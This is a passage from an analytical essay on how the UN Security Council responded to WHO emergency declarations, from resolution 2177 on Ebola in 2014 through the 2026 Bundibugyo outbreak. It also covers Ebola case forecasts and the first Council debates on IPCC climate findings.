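In the closed consultations on Liberia that followed, Samantha Power, the US ambassador and the Council's president for September, proposed an emergency session on Ebola. According to Security Council Report, the main American aim was to raise the profile of the crisis. On 15 September the Council adopted resolution 2176, which halted the reduction of UNMIL. Late that night the United States circulated a draft resolution on Ebola itself. By the time the Council voted on that draft, the United States had announced 17 treatment centres with 1,700 beds and a command centre in Monrovia with 3,000 military personnel.

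### Resolution 2177

Council members settled the text before they heard the briefings. On the afternoon of 17 September, the United States put the draft under a silence procedure, meaning it would stand unless a member objected by a deadline. The speakers at the next day's meeting could therefore explain the decision to the public but not influence it. Their remarks come from the meeting summary in the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014).

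Ban said that cases were doubling every three weeks and announced a UN emergency health mission. David Nabarro, who coordinated the UN's work on Ebola, said that the spread of the disease was "exponential" and the response "linear", and estimated that the response had to grow twentyfold. Jackson Niamah, a physician's assistant who ran an MSF treatment centre in Monrovia, said by video link that the centre was turning patients away for lack of beds and that people were dying at the front door.

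Chan reported more than 5,500 infections and called the figures vast underestimates. She also said that the caseload was pushing governments towards state failure and that the outbreak was "a threat to national security well beyond the outbreak zones". The Regulations had not required her to establish either point. Chan, a scientific official, made the link to security in person, and her claim carried the authority of an office whose expertise was not in security.

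The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, with a record 134 states as co-sponsors. It determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was "a threat to international peace and security". In the preceding sentence, members said that the outbreak was undermining the stability of the worst affected countries and, "unless contained", might lead to further civil unrest and worse political and security conditions. The forecast of unrest is conditional, like the warning about HIV in resolution 1308, but the finding of a threat is not. Because the finding concerns the outbreak's "unprecedented extent", a smaller outbreak of the same virus would not automatically fall under it.

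In the operative paragraphs the Council called on states to lift general travel and border restrictions, and to send field hospitals, laboratories, staff and aircraft. It urged them to follow the WHO's temporary recommendations and called on airlines and shipping companies to keep serving the region. It encouraged the three governments to speed up diagnosis, isolation and public education. The word "decides" appears only in the last paragraph, where the Council decides "to remain seized of the matter", the stock phrase for keeping an item on its agenda.

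Lawyers disagreed about which part of the Charter the Council had used, since the resolution does not mention Chapter VII. Opinio Juris' *The UN Security Council Takes up Ebola* (2014) said the Council had used Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, apparently because of Russian concerns. Burci and Quirin thought that the finding of a threat to peace pointed to Chapter VII, but noted that it is in the preamble and that the Council took no enforcement action. Pavone's *Infectious Diseases as a New Threat to International Peace and Security* (2016) argued that the Council had only recommended measures under Article 40, which covers provisional steps, and that the resolution was less revolutionary than many scholars supposed.

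The wording of Article 39 partly settles this. Once the Council has determined that a threat exists, the article allows it either to make recommendations or to decide on binding measures, so a finding followed only by recommendations is consistent with the article. The classification made no practical difference to any state in 2014, because the verbs were too weak to bind anyone under either chapter. It mattered mainly because a state that wanted the Council to act on a later epidemic could cite the sentence as a precedent.

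Binding language would have been most useful on the border closures. In 2004 a panel that advised Kofi Annan on new threats had envisaged the Council working with the WHO to enforce quarantines under Chapter VII. In 2014 the WHO instead needed help with states that were isolating their neighbours more than its advice warranted. The Council backed that advice, but only with another recommendation. Burci and Quirin doubted that enforcement would have worked, since an epidemic offers no obvious party to enforce against, but a government that has closed its border is such a party.

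### The forecasts that came five days late

The best-known numbers of the epidemic were published after the vote. On 23 September the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) released an estimate of up to 1.4 million cases by 20 January 2015 (Sheridan 2014, *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015*). The figure comes from a spreadsheet model in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. The model tracked people day by day as they went from susceptible to infected, incubating, infectious, and recovered or dead. It also divided the sick among treatment units, homes or community settings with some protection, and homes with none, and gave each setting its own daily risk of passing on the virus.

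The CDC team fitted the model to reports up to the end of August and projected the trend forward. This gave about 8,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 30 September and 550,000 by 20 January, with the total doubling every 18 or 19 days. To account for unreported cases, the team compared the number of hospital beds the model predicted patients would be using on 28 August with experts' estimates of the number in use. The comparison implied that there were 2.5 times as many cases as reported, which raised the January projection to roughly 1.4 million.

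Both totals assumed no further intervention and no change in behaviour, such as safer burials. Meltzer and colleagues warned that projecting about three months ahead might be more appropriate, and that the higher projections would become very unlikely once the promised aid arrived. They had built the tool to help plan further control measures, and used it to estimate the effect of delay. If the share of patients in treatment units began to rise on 23 September and reached 70% within 90 days, daily cases would peak at 1,335. If the rise began one month later, the peak would be 4,178. If it began two months later, daily cases would reach 10,184 by 20 January and still be rising.

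*Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa* (WHO Ebola Response Team, 2014) projected cases only six weeks ahead. It estimated that if control measures did not change, there would be 5,740 confirmed and probable cases in Guinea, 9,890 in Liberia and 5,000 in Sierra Leone by 2 November. Christopher Dye, a member of the team, was less cautious with reporters, saying that by 2 January "you're into hundreds of thousands" (Larson and Dosso, 2014, *Ebola cases to explode without drastic action*).

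| Projection | Released | Assumption | Projected cases | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO response plan | 28 August | Aid brings control in six to nine months | 20,000 in all | About 28,600 in all |
| WHO Ebola Response Team | 23 September | No change in control measures | 20,630 by 2 November | About 13,000 by that date |
| Meltzer and colleagues, reported cases | 23 September | No further intervention or change in behaviour | 550,000 by 20 January, Liberia and Sierra Leone | About 19,000 by that date |
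| Meltzer and colleagues, corrected | 23 September | The same, with 2.5 true cases for each reported one | 1.4 million by 20 January | No direct count possible |

The WHO team's projection was close for Sierra Leone, which had recorded about 4,800 cases by 2 November, but too high for Liberia, which had about 6,500, and Guinea, which had about 1,700. In the CDC's own check, its model was within 9% of the reported totals about two weeks ahead, but at twenty weeks it was about 29 times too high. The least alarming projection, 20,000 cases in the WHO's response plan, was the only one that assumed the response would succeed. It came nearest to the final total, although the WHO said on 16 September that it was probably too low.

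CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) attributes the lower numbers to treatment units, home care, safer burials and changes in behaviour since August. On this account, the September figures described what would have happened without action. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) also finds a fault in the models. Ebola spreads through close contact, mostly within families, so a local outbreak soon runs short of new people to infect, and frightened neighbours change their habits. Within districts, cases grew more slowly than exponentially. This was already true by April 2014 in Guéckédou, where the epidemic probably started, before any large intervention. National totals hid the slower growth because outbreaks in different districts were starting at different times. The WHO did not publish the district data until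 November.

The timing also suggests that the aid promised in September does not fully explain the epidemic's decline. Chowell and colleagues put the peak in the fortieth week of the year, around the start of October, when most of the beds that governments had promised in September did not yet exist. They think the dire early estimates probably triggered the strong international response. If so, the estimates affected the money and staff that followed the vote, but not the Council's finding or the American deployment, which both came before the estimates were published.

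US officials may have seen the CDC's work in draft. On 18 September Power spoke of a projected "steep, terrifying curve" that the world had to bend. Other projections were public by then. *Early Epidemic Dynamics of the West African 2014 Ebola Outbreak* (Fisman, Khoo and colleagues, 2014), published on 8 September, presented a simple growth model. Ban's doubling time of three weeks was enough to convey the danger without any model. The Council's resolution included no forecast or case count.

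### The UN mission

Ban had told the Council and the General Assembly on 17 September that he would set up the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER), and the Assembly endorsed the plan on 19 September in resolution 69/1. UNMEER answered to the Secretary-General. Its task was to coordinate the UN agencies in the outbreak area from headquarters in Accra, while the WHO led on health. It was neither a peacekeeping operation nor a political mission, and its existence did not depend on the Council's finding of a threat.

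UNMEER started slowly. According to Security Council Report's *Briefing and Consultations on Ebola* (2014), about 80 of its planned 283 staff were in place by 10 October, and Council members were still unsure of its role. The mission closed in July 2015. The Council's more immediate contribution was resolution 2176, which kept in place a force in Liberia that was due to shrink.

### What moved the Council

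In resolution 2177 the Council cited the WHO's designation of the outbreak as a PHEIC, recognised the organisation's "central role" and noted its response plan. In 2000, by contrast, the Council had praised UNAIDS's work but left out its estimates. However, the recital about the PHEIC comes long after the finding of a threat to peace, and the Council did not connect the two. The WHO's influence is clearest in the paragraphs on what states should do, especially on keeping borders open.

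It is doubtful that the WHO declaration influenced the Security Council's finding of a threat to peace, although it came early enough to do so. Ban kept his advice on UNMIL the same after the declaration on 8 August and changed it after the violence in Monrovia. Earlier declarations on influenza and polio had not led to such a finding. The Ebola declaration may have had an indirect effect by persuading health ministries and donors to take the disease seriously. Governments did step up their efforts in August, but cases were also rising steeply that month, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the declaration from that of the epidemic.

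Fear of state collapse did more to justify the finding. France's delegate called Ebola a threat to peace particularly because some of the affected countries were just emerging from conflict, and Rwanda and South Korea argued that it endangered the gains of peacebuilding. Chile's delegate began with the WHO's declaration but argued that Ebola threatened peace because it damaged peacebuilding. The evidence was better than anything the Council had heard about HIV, because speakers could name a country where unrest had already followed the disease. It was still thin, since the worst incident in Monrovia was a response to the quarantine and killed one person. The Global Observatory, a publication of the International Peace Institute, observed that December that health crises can kill more people than some civil wars, which is again a comparison of harms.

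The three presidents' letter removed a potentially serious objection, that a resolution would infringe sovereignty, because the affected governments themselves had asked for one. In 2000 Holbrooke had needed to assure members that a resolution on AIDS did not infringe sovereignty. The 2014 resolution's paragraphs on travel and trade appear to answer the three governments' complaint directly. However, the letter did not ask for a finding about peace, and no member proposed a special session for nearly two weeks after it.

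American leadership best explains why the Council acted in the third week of September. The United States held the presidency, proposed the meeting, wrote the draft and gathered the co-sponsors. It had also led the campaign for a resolution on AIDS in 2000. It could have acted without the Council, and had announced its deployment before the vote. It used the resolution to bring in other states, and Power asked them to bring specific pledges to the meeting.

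Russia is the most useful case for testing whether any state's position depended on the WHO's assessment. It had raised concerns about describing the outbreak as a threat to international peace and security. It voted in favour after talks with the United States in which it obtained the words "in Africa", which limited the finding geographically. In the UN's summary, its delegate spoke about medical aid and public awareness, but did not cite the WHO's declaration as a reason for the vote or endorse the finding. Colombia, which was not a Council member, told the meeting that the crisis was not strictly a security matter and that the General Assembly should decide who was competent to deal with it. When the United States proposed another Council meeting on Ebola for 14 October, Russia and several other members again argued that the Assembly should take the lead.

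## Epidemics after 2014: why WHO declarations led to different results

Resolution 2177 gave the Council a precedent for calling an epidemic a threat to international peace and security. The WHO has declared six more international emergencies since then, and the Council has not made the same finding about any of them. The table lists every declaration with the Council's resolutions and presidential statements on the disease itself, leaving out passing mentions in texts about particular countries.

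| WHO declaration | Disease | Council text on the disease | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2009 | H1N1 influenza | None | |
| 5 May 2014 | Polio | None | |
| 8 August 2014 | Ebola, West Africa | Resolution 2177 (September 2014); presidential statement (November 2014) | 41 days after; 105 days after |
| 1 February 2016 | Zika | None | |
| 17 July 2019 | Ebola, eastern Congo | Resolution 2439 (October 2018); presidential statement (August 2019) | 260 days before; 16 days after |
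| 30 January 2020 | COVID-19 | Resolution 2532 (July 2020); resolution 2565 (February 2021) | 153 days after; 393 days after |
| 23 July 2022 | Mpox | None | |
| 14 August 2024 | Mpox, a second strain | None | |
| 17 May 2026 | Ebola (Bundibugyo), Congo and Uganda | None known by early December 2026 | |

Six of the nine declarations led to no such text, and a resolution followed a declaration only twice. The number of deaths does not explain the difference. The 2009 influenza pandemic probably killed more than 100,000 people in its first year, many times the toll of the West African Ebola epidemic, but the Council ignored it. Nor does violence against health workers guarantee the Council's attention, since gunmen have killed many polio vaccinators in Pakistan, Afghanistan and Nigeria.

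### Eastern Congo, 2018: a resolution before the declaration

On 1 August 2018 the government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo announced an Ebola outbreak in North Kivu, an eastern province where dozens of armed groups were active. Health workers stop Ebola by finding everyone a patient may have infected and checking them daily for 21 days. In 2018 they also had an effective experimental vaccine, which they gave to these people and their contacts. Both methods fail if health workers cannot reach them.

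On 22 September the Allied Democratic Forces, an Islamist rebel group of Ugandan origin, attacked the city of Beni and killed at least 18 people. Response teams suspended much of their work there. Peter Salama, the WHO's head of emergencies, soon reported that on one day the teams had been unable to reach about 80% of the contacts in and around the city.

The WHO's Emergency Committee met on 17 October and advised against declaring an international emergency. Thirteen days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2439. There were then fewer than 300 cases, compared with more than 5,500 when the Council adopted resolution 2177. Members condemned the attacks by armed groups and demanded safe access for medical staff. They expressed concern that insecurity was hampering the response and helping the virus spread, but did not call the outbreak itself a threat to peace.

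The committee and the Council were judging different things. The committee had to consider, among other things, whether the disease endangered other countries, and Ebola did not spread to Uganda until June 2019. The Council could act before then because Congo's war was already on its agenda and it had a large peacekeeping mission, MONUSCO, in the province. The Council also routinely demands that armed groups let doctors through. Such a resolution did not go against the Congolese government's interests, since its army was fighting the same groups.

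Members had also reversed their causal claim. In 2014 they said that an epidemic might bring unrest, and in 2018 they said that violence was spreading an epidemic. The evidence that violence spreads disease had turned out to be weak for HIV, but it was much stronger for Ebola, because researchers can track, district by district, what happens after an attack stops contact tracing. *The exacerbation of Ebola outbreaks by conflict in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (Wells et al., 2019) estimated with a transmission model that violent events had reversed the epidemic's decline. The study came out a year after the vote, so members had relied on reports from the field.

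The Emergency Committee declined to recommend a declaration twice more, in April and June 2019. In June it judged that a declaration would bring little benefit and might lead to travel and trade restrictions that would harm Congo. WHO officials had expressed much the same worry in their 2014 emails about West Africa. The committee changed its advice in July after a case appeared in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border, and the WHO declared the emergency on 17 July. On 2 August the Council adopted a presidential statement repeating its concern about the outbreak and about access for health workers.

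That statement is the Council text on epidemics most plausibly prompted by a declaration, as it came 16 days later with no other obvious trigger. It also added the least, because the members had agreed on the substance the previous October. The attacks continued throughout the epidemic. Gunmen killed a WHO epidemiologist, Richard Mouzoko, in the city of Butembo in April 2019. The epidemic had killed about 2,300 people by the time it ended in June 2020.

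### COVID-19: five months over one organisation's name

When the WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, it knew of about 7,800 cases, fewer than 100 of them outside China. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021), which the WHO set up at the request of governments, concluded in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* that the declaration could have come at least a week earlier. More damagingly, the panel found that most governments did little after the declaration, and it called February 2020 a lost month. One of the panel's two chairs was Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who as president of Liberia had signed the August 2014 letter asking for a UN resolution on Ebola.

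The Council responded more slowly than governments did. China held the presidency in March, and its ambassador, Zhang Jun, maintained that the epidemic was a public health matter outside the Council's business. On 23 March Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global ceasefire so that countries at war could deal with the virus. The Council first met on the pandemic on 9 April, in a closed video conference, after elected members pressed for a meeting.

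France and Tunisia drafted a resolution to support the ceasefire. No member openly opposed the ceasefire, although Russia and the United States wanted to exempt military operations against terrorist groups. The main obstacle was disagreement over whether to mention the WHO. President Donald Trump accused the organisation of repeating China's early assurances about the virus and suspended American funding on 14 April. American diplomats refused any reference to the WHO, and China insisted on one. In early May the drafters proposed the phrase "specialized health agencies", which would have covered the WHO without naming it. Diplomats from other countries believed Washington had accepted this, but the United States rejected it on 8 May.

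The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, had acknowledged the WHO's leading role in a resolution on 20 April. In the Council, the two governments could hold up a text that the other thirteen members were ready to support. Neither government denied that the virus was spreading or deadly. In the terms of Cash and colleagues, the WHO had lost its legitimacy with one permanent member, but all five still found its case counts credible.

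The Council finally adopted resolution 2532 on 1 July 2020. The vote was unanimous, and the text did not mention the WHO. By then there had been more than 10 million confirmed cases and half a million deaths. Members demanded an immediate end to hostilities in all situations on the Council's agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days, but exempted operations against groups such as Islamic State and al-Qaeda.

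The preamble to resolution 2532, on COVID-19, copies the words "unprecedented extent" from resolution 2177, on Ebola, but replaces "a threat to international peace and security" with "likely to endanger" its maintenance. The new wording matches Article 34 in Chapter VI, on situations the Council may investigate, rather than Article 39. The Council thus made a weaker finding about COVID-19, which had reached nearly every country, than about Ebola, which was concentrated in three. Few armed groups changed their plans. Colombia's ELN guerrillas had declared a truce in April in response to Guterres's appeal, but let it lapse after a month.

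The Council then adopted Resolution 2565, drafted by the United Kingdom, on 26 February 2021. By that time, ten countries had given three-quarters of all vaccine doses, and Guterres said 130 countries had received none. The Council called for pauses in fighting so that health workers could vaccinate people in war zones. It also supported COVAX, a vaccine-sharing scheme that the WHO ran jointly with other organisations, but kept the "likely to endanger" wording. Medical urgency alone had not produced an agreed text the previous spring, but the dispute about the WHO eased five weeks before the resolution, when President Joe Biden cancelled the American withdrawal that Trump had given notice of in July 2020.

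### A higher alarm, and a permanent member outside the WHO

One lesson that governments drew from 2020 was that the WHO's alarm had only one setting. Many began to act only after 11 March, when the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, described COVID-19 as a pandemic, a word that then had no legal meaning in the International Health Regulations. Governments agreed amendments in June 2024, and these came into force on 19 September 2025. They created the "pandemic emergency", which is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

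- it has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, including to travel and trade, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid and fair international action, coordinated across whole governments and societies.

The condition about social disruption is closer to the Council's concerns than anything in the older criteria, though it does not require a judgement about conflict. The Director-General's recommendations remain non-binding at the higher level. All the conditions must be met, so a deadly disease that spreads through close contact, such as Ebola, is unlikely to qualify even if it devastates one country.

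The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025. Trump had ordered a second withdrawal from the WHO on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, after the required year's notice. The WHO lost its largest contributor, and its budget for 2026 and 2027 is about a fifth smaller than it had first proposed. The Council's rules have not changed, and the United States still cannot veto an invitation to the WHO to speak. But the United States, which refused to name the WHO in 2020, is no longer a member of the organization.

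Governments had planned to approve a political declaration on pandemics by consensus on 25 September 2026, but the United States and a few others objected. The General Assembly adopted it on 12 October by 153 votes to three, with the United States, Argentina and Israel against (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus*, 2026). In the Security Council, one member's objection is enough to stop a presidential statement.

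### Bundibugyo Ebola, 2026

On 15 May 2026, the Congolese government announced an outbreak in Ituri, the province north of North Kivu. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus that caused the West African epidemic. Bundibugyo had no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros declared an emergency two days later, before convening the Emergency Committee, whereas in 2014 Chan had waited for the committee's advice.

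Tedros acted partly because the evidence was thin. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and two people with no apparent link to each other had fallen ill in Uganda's capital within 24 hours, which suggested that the true outbreak was much larger. The statement lists insecurity among the conditions that increase the risk of spread and specifies that the event was not a pandemic emergency.

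The suspicion proved right, and the epidemic grew faster than any earlier Ebola epidemic. Carl Skau, the acting head of the World Food Programme, said in late July that 1,000 people had died in two months, a toll that took eight months to reach in West Africa, according to Xinhua's *UN officials urge stronger Ebola response in DR Congo* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
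| 16 May | 10, including two in Uganda | 80 suspected in Ituri |
| Secretary-General's report of 19 June | 808 | 192 |
| 25 August | 5,713 | 2,744 |

Uganda stopped transmission and had no new cases after 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), but the committee regarded the continuing growth in Congo as "of grave concern". By mid-November, confirmed cases had passed 11,000. Cases were falling in Bunia, the capital of Ituri, but the virus was moving into more remote and dangerous areas. The WHO had counted 80 attacks on health sites and workers by then, according to The Straits Times' *UN hails progress in Ebola response, cites insecurity as biggest challenge* (2026). Médecins Sans Frontières considered the epidemic still out of control.

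This was the second-worst Ebola epidemic on record, in a war zone with UN peacekeepers, so it combined the scale that had alarmed Council members in 2014 with the attacks that had moved them to act in 2018. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) suggested that members could use resolution 2439 as a guide and ask the WHO for a briefing on how insecurity might hamper the response.

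Instead they discussed Ebola as one problem among many in Congo. On 26 June, James Swan, the head of MONUSCO, told members there was a considerable risk that the epidemic would spread further because it was in an area of active conflict. This was 40 days after the declaration, almost exactly as long as the Council had taken to adopt resolution 2177. The United Nations' *Stay Course towards Durable Peace in Democratic Republic of the Congo* records that Denmark, Greece and Latvia called the outbreak an extra burden on a country already in crisis. France wanted humanitarian flights to resume through Goma's airport, and the United States mentioned MONUSCO's part in the response. In *The UK is deeply concerned about the Ebola outbreak in eastern DRC*, Young had argued at a meeting on Central Africa that the fighting made the response harder. As in 2018, members mostly treated war as a cause of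 the epidemic's spread, and did not argue that the epidemic would cause war.

No separate resolution or presidential statement followed in those weeks. The Council renewed its sanctions on Congolese armed groups on 29 June in resolution 2825, and Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews DRC sanctions regime* (2026) does not mention Ebola in its account of the text. Both presidential statements of the first half of 2026 concerned cooperation with Arab regional organisations, according to Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecast August 2026* (2026), which lists no Ebola meeting in July. Ebola was again an expected subject when the Council met on Congo on 29 September. News coverage of the epidemic up to late November mentions no Council text devoted to it.

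The lack of a text had practical consequences. In the United Nations' *The situation concerning the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, an automatic transcript of the June meeting, Swan says MONUSCO was supporting the Ebola response "within its means" while carrying out its mandated tasks. The UN's cash shortage had reduced the mission's medical support and early warning, according to Security Council Report's *Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). From 4 June, Bangladeshi troops guarded health workers from a mobile base in Mongbwalu, one of the worst-hit areas (MONUSCO, 2026). Swan also complained that closed borders were obstructing the response, although neighbouring states had begun to let aid workers through. The Council had called on governments to lift such restrictions in 2014, but in 2026 the WHO gave the same advice without the Council's formal support.

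Several explanations fit the record, but none is proven. Congo's own priorities may have mattered most. The country had a seat on the Council in 2026 and held the presidency in July. According to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), it chose natural resources and sexual violence in war for its two main events. In the UN's summary of the June meeting, Congo's delegate spoke about Rwanda, the M23 rebels Rwanda supports, and stolen minerals. Congo did join a statement by the African members, read out by Liberia, that welcomed the work on Ebola. But unlike the three presidents in 2014, it does not seem to have asked for a resolution.

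Existing negotiations on Congo were also stalled. France had proposed a presidential statement in March on MONUSCO's role in monitoring a ceasefire, and China and Russia argued that the conditions for that role did not yet exist. A French draft on Ebola might have reopened the argument. No permanent member took up the epidemic as the United States had done in 2014. Washington had broken with the WHO, but no one has reported that American diplomats blocked a text, and they spoke favourably of the response in June.

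Guterres complained to reporters of a "virus of indifference" on 27 August, when the UN's humanitarian plan for Congo was 48% funded, according to Xinhua's *UN chief regrets lack of int'l attention to Ebola, calls for action* (2026). Article 99 would have allowed him to bring the epidemic before the Council. In late November WHO (2026) updated its recommendations and called for better security, which it cannot provide. MONUSCO's mandate expires on 20 December 2026, and Council members could add the Ebola response to the mission's tasks when they renew it.

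### When a declaration carried weight

Nine declarations, made in very different circumstances, are too few to isolate a cause, but they rule out some explanations. A fast declaration did not produce a fast response from the Council. The WHO made its declaration 19 weeks after notification in 2014 and two days after the government's announcement in 2026, yet the Council's stronger text followed the slower declaration. This is partly because cases were soaring and Monrovia was close to disorder when the WHO acted in 2014, while there were ten confirmed cases when it acted in 2026. An early declaration is better for controlling a disease, but it is no longer news by the time diplomats recognise the danger.

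A war and a peacekeeping mission in the affected area made a Council text more likely but did not guarantee one. Mpox in 2024, like Ebola in 2018, was centred in eastern Congo, with the same mission and many of the same armed groups. But mpox killed a much smaller share of its patients, attacks on the people treating it never became the main obstacle, and the Council left it to the WHO. The 2026 epidemic did have such attacks and still led to no Council text, so attacks were not sufficient either.

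WHO declarations had the most effect when an influential member of the Council wanted to use them. In 2014 the United States did, with the support of the affected governments, and no permanent member was in dispute with the WHO. Members could then cite the declaration as common ground and tell other states to follow the WHO's advice on borders. In 2019 a declaration gave members a reason to repeat a position they already held. The 2020 declaration carried little weight while two permanent members were fighting over the WHO, and the resolution that eventually passed did not mention the organisation.

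## Climate change: IPCC reports in Council debates since 2007

The WHO declared the 2026 Ebola emergency two days after Congo announced the outbreak. The IPCC, which reviews climate research for governments, does not declare emergencies. Its assessments take years, and its member governments approve the main conclusions line by line before publication. This gives the findings a standing that the HIV estimates and Ebola case counts never had, since diplomats who dispute them are disputing a text that their own governments approved. Even so, the Council has never adopted a resolution on climate change as a general danger to peace. Russia vetoed the only draft that came to a vote, in December 2021.

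### How an IPCC report is made

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather and climate agency, and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are governments, and its authors work unpaid. Its three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of warming and adaptation to it, and ways of cutting emissions.

Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), experts meet to draft an outline, and governments then decide whether to produce the report and what its scope, schedule and budget will be. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but the bureau of each working group, a committee that governments elect, selects them. The bureau must aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of men and women, and a mix of new and experienced authors. Each team should normally include at least two people from developing countries.

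Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Experts and governments then review the second draft for at least another eight weeks, and each government sends a single set of comments. The authors must describe rival views that have significant scientific support. The IPCC eventually publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' answers.

The IPCC expresses uncertainty in fixed terms. It rates its confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on the strength of the evidence and how far the studies agree. When it can quantify a probability, it uses a second scale, on which "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. In February 2007 the IPCC concluded that greenhouse gases from human activity were "very likely" the cause of most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century, up from "likely" in its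 previous assessment in 2001. Participants in the Council's debate on AIDS had no comparable way to distinguish firm figures from guesses.

In the last stage, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the lead authors check that each sentence remains consistent with the underlying chapters. Delegates only "accept" the full report, meaning that they find it comprehensive, objective and balanced without having discussed every line. The chapters remain the authors' responsibility. Delegates decide by consensus, so a determined delegation can hold up a sentence for hours and may get it softened.

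A government's approval of an IPCC summary creates no legal duty, but it has political force, because a government that let a sentence pass when it could have objected cannot easily tell the Security Council that the science is doubtful. Approval commits governments only to the findings about hazards, so a government that approves a sentence about rising seas has not accepted that rising seas cause wars. The IPCC also cannot recommend that the Council act, because its summaries must be "policy-relevant but policy-neutral".

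Reaching this agreement takes time. Assessments appear every five to seven years (The Brussels Times, *UN fails to agree on climate science report*, 2026). The IPCC finished its sixth assessment in March 2023 (IPCC, 2025), and governments still have not settled when the seventh will appear. In October 2026, they met in Addis Ababa and failed to agree on a timetable for the sixth time in a row (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four remaining options. The last of the three working-group reports would come out in September 2028 under the fastest option and in July 2029 under the slowest.

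Small island states, the least developed countries and many rich ones want all three reports in time for a review of progress under the Paris Agreement in late 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a longer schedule protects scientific rigour, eases the burden of reviewing drafts and lets more countries take part, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). The argument about participation has some force, because a small government may have only a few people able to review thousands of pages. But a delay would keep the newest findings on impacts and emissions out of the 2028 review. On 4 December governments agreed on a budget for 2027 and put off a decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (Carbon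 Brief, 2026).

### April 2007: the first debate

The United Kingdom, which held the Council's presidency in April 2007, sent members a concept paper on energy, security and climate on 5 April. The next day, in Brussels, governments finished approving the second volume of the IPCC's Fourth Assessment, on impacts. The Council met on 17 April and heard more than 50 speakers. Security Council Report's *Energy, Security and Climate* (2007) compared the British proposal with the American initiative on AIDS in January 2000, because both raised doubts about whether the subject belonged in the Council.

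In the UN Security Council's morning debate, recorded in *S/PV.5663* (2007), Slovakia's foreign minister, Ján Kubiš, cited the new IPCC assessment for its finding that rivers, glaciers, wildlife and coasts were already responding to greenhouse gases. On security, he argued instead that it was "not difficult to imagine" the problems that would follow from lost farmland and displaced people. Italy's representative cited the IPCC on the seriousness of warming, but on the danger to peace cited the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, and a report promoted by the United Nations Foundation. Italy also warned, without giving a source, that more than 50 million people might have to move by 2010.

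Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, who chaired the meeting, also relied on the Stern Review when she opened the debate. She argued that an unstable climate would worsen some of the main causes of conflict, such as migration and competition for resources. Belgium's ambassador asked for a deeper analysis of the security implications of climate change, based on the IPCC's reports, and so came closest to acknowledging that nobody had yet done one.

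The UN Security Council's *S/PV.5663 (Resumption 1)* (2007), the record of the afternoon session, shows most clearly how a state could accept the science of climate change but reject the Council's role in addressing it. Egypt's delegate said that recent studies left no room for doubt about the dangers of climate change, but in the same speech called the claim that it fell within the Council's mandate "exaggerated". Egypt argued that the subject belonged in the General Assembly and under the UN's climate treaty, and that rich countries were using the Council to avoid their responsibility for emissions. Pakistan, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main coalition of developing countries, similarly argued in Group of 77's *Security Council Open Debate on Energy, Security and Climate* (2007) that the Charter gives peace and security to the Council, and economic and social development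 to other bodies. China's ambassador added that the Council lacked the professional competence to handle climate change.

The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported that India's ambassador, Nirupam Sen, responded to the security argument by saying that if warming threatened peace, rich countries could reduce the threat considerably by cutting their emissions and energy use.

The Pacific island states had the strongest reply. Papua New Guinea's delegate told the Council that the dangers to small island states were "no less serious" than those facing peoples threatened by guns and bombs, and that a rise of half a metre in sea level could put the survival of many island populations at risk (United Nations, 2007). This argument does not depend on warming causing a war, because losing its territory threatens a state's existence even in peacetime. It also uses the kind of finding the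 IPCC makes, on sea-level rise, more directly than any argument about migration or scarce water could. It is unclear whether the Charter's drafters would have called such a loss a threat to international peace. Council members adopted no text.

### From a statement to a paragraph on Lake Chad

Pacific island states took their case to the General Assembly, which in 2009 invited the UN's main organs to do more about climate change, including its possible security implications. The Secretary-General then reported on those implications and described climate change as a "threat multiplier", meaning that it makes existing dangers worse. In July 2011 Germany, as Council president, brought the subject back to the Council. Achim Steiner, head of the UN Environment Programme, briefed members. Nauru's president, Marcus Stephen, spoke for the Pacific islands and asked how the debate would go if pollution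 from the islands were threatening the existence of the big emitters.

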